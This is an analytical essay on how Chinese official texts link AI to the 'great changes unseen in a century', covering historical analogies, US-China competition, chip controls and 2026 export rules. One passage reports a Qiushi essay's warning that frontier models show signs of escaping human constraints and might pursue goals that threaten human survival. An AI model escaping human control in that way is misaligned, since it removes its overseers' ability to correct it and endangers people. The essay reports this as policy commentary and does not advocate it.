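Xi made no such comparison. The full text of the speech does not mention the Qing, the Opium Wars or China's late start in industry. Its only references to China's past are to recent AI policy and some old sayings. Analysts make the link to history. CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) reports their view that the warning draws on "a long-standing domestic narrative" about the consequences of missing earlier technological revolutions. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026), an essay written before the speech, places Chinese AI policy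 in a longer history of using science for development and state-building.

The analysts' reading is plausible, because "new" implies an older injustice and Chinese listeners learned about one at school. But Xi was talking about what might happen to other countries, and he did not mention the late Qing when he spoke to China's own scientists that month. Chinese accounts of the decline also do not all treat technology as the main cause. Zhang Yunling blames backward institutions and says the Qing was already in terminal decline when the West industrialised.

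### The *Qiushi* warning

The plainest official statement that AI is a cause of the great changes is in Qing Yuan's essay of 16 November 2026, which says the technology is "profoundly reshaping" the structure of international power (国际力量格局). Much of the rest of the essay is about making rules for AI. International negotiations take years, and the forums don't coordinate. When flaws turned up in widely used open-source models in 2026, countries had different rules for reporting them, and companies in dozens of countries suffered losses.

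The essay is best known for its warning about human survival. After discussing faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. He adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. The 2019 white paper had mentioned a threat to human "existence" only in its English version, whereas this essay made the point in Chinese in a Party journal.

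jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The same post notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Caution is sensible here. Qing Yuan quotes the Shanghai speech at length, but the sentence about survival is not from Xi, who spoke only of losing control.

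| Text | Place given to AI | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo session, 2018 | Cause; field of competition | Related: "profound changes" |
| Tan's lecture, 2018 | Field of competition | Related: "new round of industrial transformation" |
| Jin, 2019 | Cause, as one of five technologies | Xi's phrase |
| Zhang, 2019 | Cause; field of competition; danger | Xi's phrase |
| Politburo session, 2025 | Field of competition and rule-making | Related: "new round of technological revolution" |
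| Speech to scientists, July 2026 | Field of competition and rule-making; growing risk | Related: "new round of technological revolution" |
| Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Beside the great changes, link unstated; field of rule-making; risk of lost control | Xi's phrase, shortened |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Cause; field of competition and rule-making; danger to human survival | Xi's phrase, shortened |

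### Can the frame hold a common danger?

Li's changed situation included a "powerful enemy", and the great changes are likewise about some countries gaining on others. An AI system that no government controls doesn't fit easily into either account. On 27 November, *Qiushi* published an online extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). It keeps the warning about human survival but omits both sentences that mention the great changes, which shows how easily the two subjects can be separated.

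The full essay uses the great changes to explain why the danger is hard to manage. Qing Yuan says that geopolitical rivalry has spread into technology and that "certain countries" have imposed export controls and formed exclusive clubs. As a result, the great powers trust each other less and can hardly cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment. This account is reasonable but one-sided, because China was also pursuing an advantage, as Xi's instructions to the Politburo and the scientists show.

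Zhang's article suggests that the "great changes" can include a shared danger. He counts climate change among them and thinks it may prove the most influential this century, because it affects the conditions in which everyone lives. He also recounts how governments signed climate agreements and the United States then withdrew, an example of how countries can agree that they share a danger and still argue about who should pay to prevent it.

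Xiaomeng Lu, in the DigiChina forum, thinks safety may be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests are starting to overlap. Beijing has more reason to discuss it now that Chinese models are near the frontier, though she can't yet tell whether the shift in tone is strategic or opportunistic. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

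Qing Yuan's remedies are modest compared with the danger. The essay calls for safety limits that no one may cross, but proposes building trust first through uncontroversial work such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The hard case would be a safety measure that made a country lose its position, such as a pause that left China behind the United States. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Neither he nor Qing Yuan says whether speed or steadiness should come first if AI can't have both.

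## What the historical comparison implies for competition with the United States

Speed matters most if AI will decide which countries lead the world. The argument that it will do so starts from history and has five steps:

1. Technological revolutions reorder world power.
2. China missed the earlier ones and paid for it.
3. AI is such a revolution.
4. The balance of power is already moving China's way.
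5. China must therefore lead in AI, or at least never depend on other countries for it.

None of the official texts discussed so far sets out the whole argument. Xi made the historical part of it in May 2016, a year and a half before he adopted the phrase "great changes unseen in a century". He told China's scientists that technological revolutions always change the pattern of world development, and that modern China had repeatedly missed them and fallen from a world power to a country that others bullied. Jin Canrong makes a similar case, and Xi has told the Politburo that AI is leading the current revolution and that China should be ahead in it. The 2019 white paper makes a mild version of the claim about the balance of power, which scholars state bluntly.

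The steps in this argument aren't fully consistent. If technology decides who leads, the outcome is still open. But if the balance is shifting irreversibly, as Xi said in 2017, China has less need to win in any one technology. The conclusion also combines two aims, leading the world in AI and not depending on foreign AI, though a country can achieve the second without the first.

### Does power go to the inventors?

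Jin assumes that the countries that create a technology gain the power it brings. The American political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the usual theory, a country invents something, dominates the new industry that makes it and takes the profits until others catch up. Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which raise productivity mainly in the industries that use them. These gains take decades, and the country that adopts the technology most widely benefits most. He argues that wide adoption depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

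In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it widely adopted machine tools in its factories and trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but Japan then lagged in adopting computers across the rest of its economy.

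If Ding is right, China could build the best AI model in the world and gain little from it. He has argued that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it, so people who judge the country by its inventions overrate it. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 addresses this weakness by setting a target of more than 70% adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI may be an exception. In *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系*, a study of AI and international relations over the following decade, Huang Zhong (2019) argues that chips and algorithms improve so quickly, and cost so much to develop, that the winner may take everything. AI that writes software may also reduce the need for engineers, on which Ding's argument depends.

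On the economy, though, Huang comes close to Ding. He expected China and the United States to face similar technical opportunities, so the country whose economic institutions made better use of AI would come out ahead. Yan Xuetong, a prominent scholar at Tsinghua University, puts politics first. *Reference News* (参考消息), which interviewed him, summarises his theory as the claim that a rising power succeeds when its political leadership is stronger than the dominant state's.

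### What the Qing defeat teaches

The lesson of 1895 depends on why China lost. If it lost because it lacked modern ships, the equivalent today is a lack of advanced chips, and China should get as many as it can. If it lost mainly because of poor training and organisation, as the land war suggests, the lesson is about institutions and steady funding, and it supports Ding's argument better than Jin's.

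The Qing case supports a narrower rule than complete self-reliance, which is that a country shouldn't depend on a rival for what it would need in a conflict. Japan also industrialised late, and British and French yards built most of the main warships with which it beat Li Hongzhang's fleet. Japan could rely on foreign suppliers and still win because they were willing to sell. Li's imported coal and steel were a danger only if a supplier turned hostile. The rule applies to China today because American companies design the leading AI chips.

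### Has AI changed the military balance?

Huang doubted it would do so within ten years. He limited his forecast to AI that outperforms people only at particular tasks, and argued that nuclear weapons would still determine the relative strength of the great powers. AI could make a warhead more accurate, but he saw no real difference between one that lands a millimetre from its target and one that lands a kilometre away. The other side might still have time to retaliate, and a large nuclear war would ruin the attacker's climate too. But he expected AI to start an arms race and make Western countries more willing to attack weak countries.

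Others have since given AI more weight. In *The PLA in a Complex Security Environment*, Kim Fassler (2025) quotes a writer who argued in China's military newspaper in 2021 that whoever mastered cutting-edge military technology would hold the strategic advantage in future wars.

Computer security provides stronger evidence. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos have shown how AI could strengthen cyberattacks. This has worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. Huang's argument about deterrence may still hold, but a cyberattack on a power grid or military network can weaken a country without nuclear weapons. China and the United States have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, which suggests neither takes deterrence for granted.

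### Is the balance moving China's way?

How close China is to overtaking the United States depends on the measure. Lin Hongyu (2019), in *当前中美关系与百年未有之大变局*, points out that China already had the world's largest economy at purchasing power parity. At market exchange rates, Chinese output was about three-quarters of American output in 2021 but under two-thirds in 2024, by World Bank figures. Ren Jingjing, a scholar whom Doshi quotes, wrote in 2019 that China's GDP might be well above America's by 2030, which now looks very unlikely at market rates. In AI, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI still lead, according to AsiaOne.

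Not every Chinese scholar was confident of China's rise to begin with. An essay from the 2019 seminar, translated by the Center for Strategic Translation, raises the question of whether China will keep closing the gap or fall back as Japan did after the late 1980s. According to the essay, very few great powers have ever truly succeeded in rising.

### Displacement, patience or defence

Doshi reads the phrase as evidence that China wants to displace the United States as the world's leading state by 2049. He argues that China has followed three strategies since the end of the Cold War, adopting each after reassessing American strength. It first quietly weakened American influence in Asia, then began building its own regional order after 2008, and has pursued both aims worldwide since 2017. He expects China to try to seize the "fourth industrial revolution" as part of this effort.

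Doshi's evidence for the goal includes a prediction in a 2017 Xinhua editorial that China would "re-ascend to the top of the world" by 2050. He also quotes Zhang Yunling, whose foreign policy views he describes as generally liberal, as expecting China to rank first in overall strength by then. These are forecasts of China's position more than plans to push the United States down. Doshi acknowledges that Xi himself often refers to American decline only indirectly.

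Liu Jianfei, a dean at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, wrote in 2019 that American resistance could delay the great changes but not alter their direction. He hoped the United States would accept the end of its hegemony gracefully, though he admitted that it was still the stronger country. His claim about delay is nearly impossible to test, because anyone who believes it can count every Chinese setback as a delay. The Marxist scholar Liu Rui warns against assuming that history moves in a straight line.

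Zhu Feng warned that triumphant talk could backfire. The more momentum China's rise seemed to have, he wrote, the more Western countries would fear losing their advantages and the harder they would try to contain it. Doshi, for example, used confident Chinese essays as evidence of a plan to displace the United States, and then became director for China on President Biden's National Security Council. His appointment doesn't show that the essays caused American policy, since American officials could see China's growing strength for themselves.

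Fassler, a State Department official writing in a personal capacity, considers her account compatible with Doshi's but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Party leaders believe history follows laws that the Party can discover, so they start by judging where the world is heading and then look for ways to use the trend. Leaders who are certain a multipolar world is coming can tolerate temporary setbacks. Fassler argues that this confidence reduces time pressure and may allow short-term compromises, provided they don't harm China's long-term goals.

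The best objection, found in Fassler's own chapter, is that leaders can be sure of the outcome and still be in a hurry. In 2020 Xi told the Party's Central Committee that China had once followed the trend but now had to "go against the wind". Fassler thinks Beijing regards the next five to ten years as critical, and she expects China to act more boldly when a trend moves in its favour. AI could add to the urgency, because if an early lead keeps growing, a country that falls behind might never catch up.

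A third reading is defensive and does not assume that Chinese leaders believe America is declining. Leaders brought up on the history of the century of humiliation may find it intolerable that a rival controls technology China needs, whatever the balance of power. In an April 2020 speech, Xi called for supply chains that China could control. He also wanted foreign production to depend more on China, so that China could retaliate if other countries cut off supplies. His stated purpose was defensive, but this dependence would give China power over other countries, so this reading is hard to distinguish from Doshi's.

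### Chip controls and China's response

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. AsiaOne reports that the controls have so far helped keep American companies ahead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. China would try to make its own chips under all three readings, so its efforts to do so don't help us choose between them.

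In 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a deliberately weakened AI chip. Bloomberg reported that August that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid it. If the government only wanted to overtake the United States quickly, it would probably have let companies buy every chip they could. Discouraging purchases makes more sense if it was worried about depending on American chips, though it may also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales.

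Open-source models are more ambiguous evidence. They could make other countries rely on Chinese technology, as Doshi's reading would predict. But companies also have commercial reasons to release them, and a purely defensive government would hesitate to give its rival free use of its best work. Beijing was hesitating by July 2026, when Reuters reported that officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Trivium China remarked at the time that Washington was moving to restrict access to the same models from the American side.

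On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The announcement by the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry puts 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation shows how the rules would treat different cases:

| Case | Proposed treatment |
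|---|---|
| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Banned |
| AI that helps to find software flaws | Restricted |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Controlled, with easier licensing on a Chinese company's own cloud |
| New open-source release | Near-automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open source or papers | Outside the controls |
| Use through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |

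Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. The Chinese analysts it quotes say China once relied on imported technology but now exports technology as well. Chinese officials are now deciding which technologies to withhold from other countries, while Li faced the risk that foreign suppliers would refuse to sell to China.

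Exporters had to begin registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately. Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing still supports open release but now supervises it.

The bans on malicious code and sensitive models fit the defensive reading. The ministry also promised easier exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. That promise fits Doshi's reading better, because it rewards countries for joining an institution that China promoted.

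The timing gives Fassler's reading some support. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the two governments had recently agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI, after Xi visited the United States. In September they also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China was willing to compromise on particular matters while tightening its control over technology. But many rivals who trade with each other behave this way, whatever they believe about history.

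| Conduct | Reading it fits best | Would it have happened without the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Making its own chips | All three | Yes; American controls were reason enough |
| Discouraging purchases of the H20 | Defensive | Probably |
| Supporting open-source models | Doshi's, in part | Probably; companies had commercial reasons |
| Draft export controls | Mainly defensive | Probably; China has revised the list repeatedly since 2001 |
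| Easier exports within the new organisation | Doshi's | Less certain |
| Tariff cuts and AI talks | Fassler's | Probably |

The ambition to lead in AI is also older than Xi's use of the phrase. In July 2017, five months before he first used it, the government published its plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a question-and-answer text carried by ifeng, the commerce ministry's spokesman called the draft controls routine, said they targeted no country and pointed out that other major economies control exports too. The list's long history supports his account, though a spokesman would be expected to give it in any case.

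### How far slogans guide policy

China's AI rules often start with people well below Xi. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that top leaders sometimes set priorities but "have not been the key players" in shaping the country's AI regulations. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers did much to shape them, starting from the Party's long-standing worries about online content. But those regulations were domestic, and leaders may well take a closer interest in export controls aimed at a rival.

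Official slogans can also stay the same while officials' views change. In December 2025 Chinese spokesmen answered a new American security strategy with stock phrases. *Beijing Starts to Unpack the US National Security Strategy* (2025), by the American research organisation CNA, explains that the spokesmen's job is mainly to repeat established positions. New wording has to wait for long internal discussion, so its absence is weak evidence that nobody is reconsidering.

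But Party phrases do guide officials. Xi has said that leading officials must keep both national rejuvenation and the great changes in mind as the starting point for planning. Fassler explains that the shortened form of the phrase, which Xi used in Shanghai, marks it as an established guideline that officials should understand without explanation. Lin calls the great changes a strategic judgement that serves as the basis for foreign policy.

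Yet scholars who accept the judgement recommend different things. Dai Changzheng, in *The International Environment and China's Role*, wants China to deepen ties with developing countries and take an active part in global institutions. Zhang, in *How to Recognize the Great Changes to Come in this Century*, fears that power is spreading out just when climate change requires strong international government, and wants developed Western countries to help. Neither recommendation requires China to beat the United States in AI. The phrase probably has more influence on what officials can't propose than on what they do propose. A plan that assumed permanent American leadership would contradict the Party's judgement of where the world is going.
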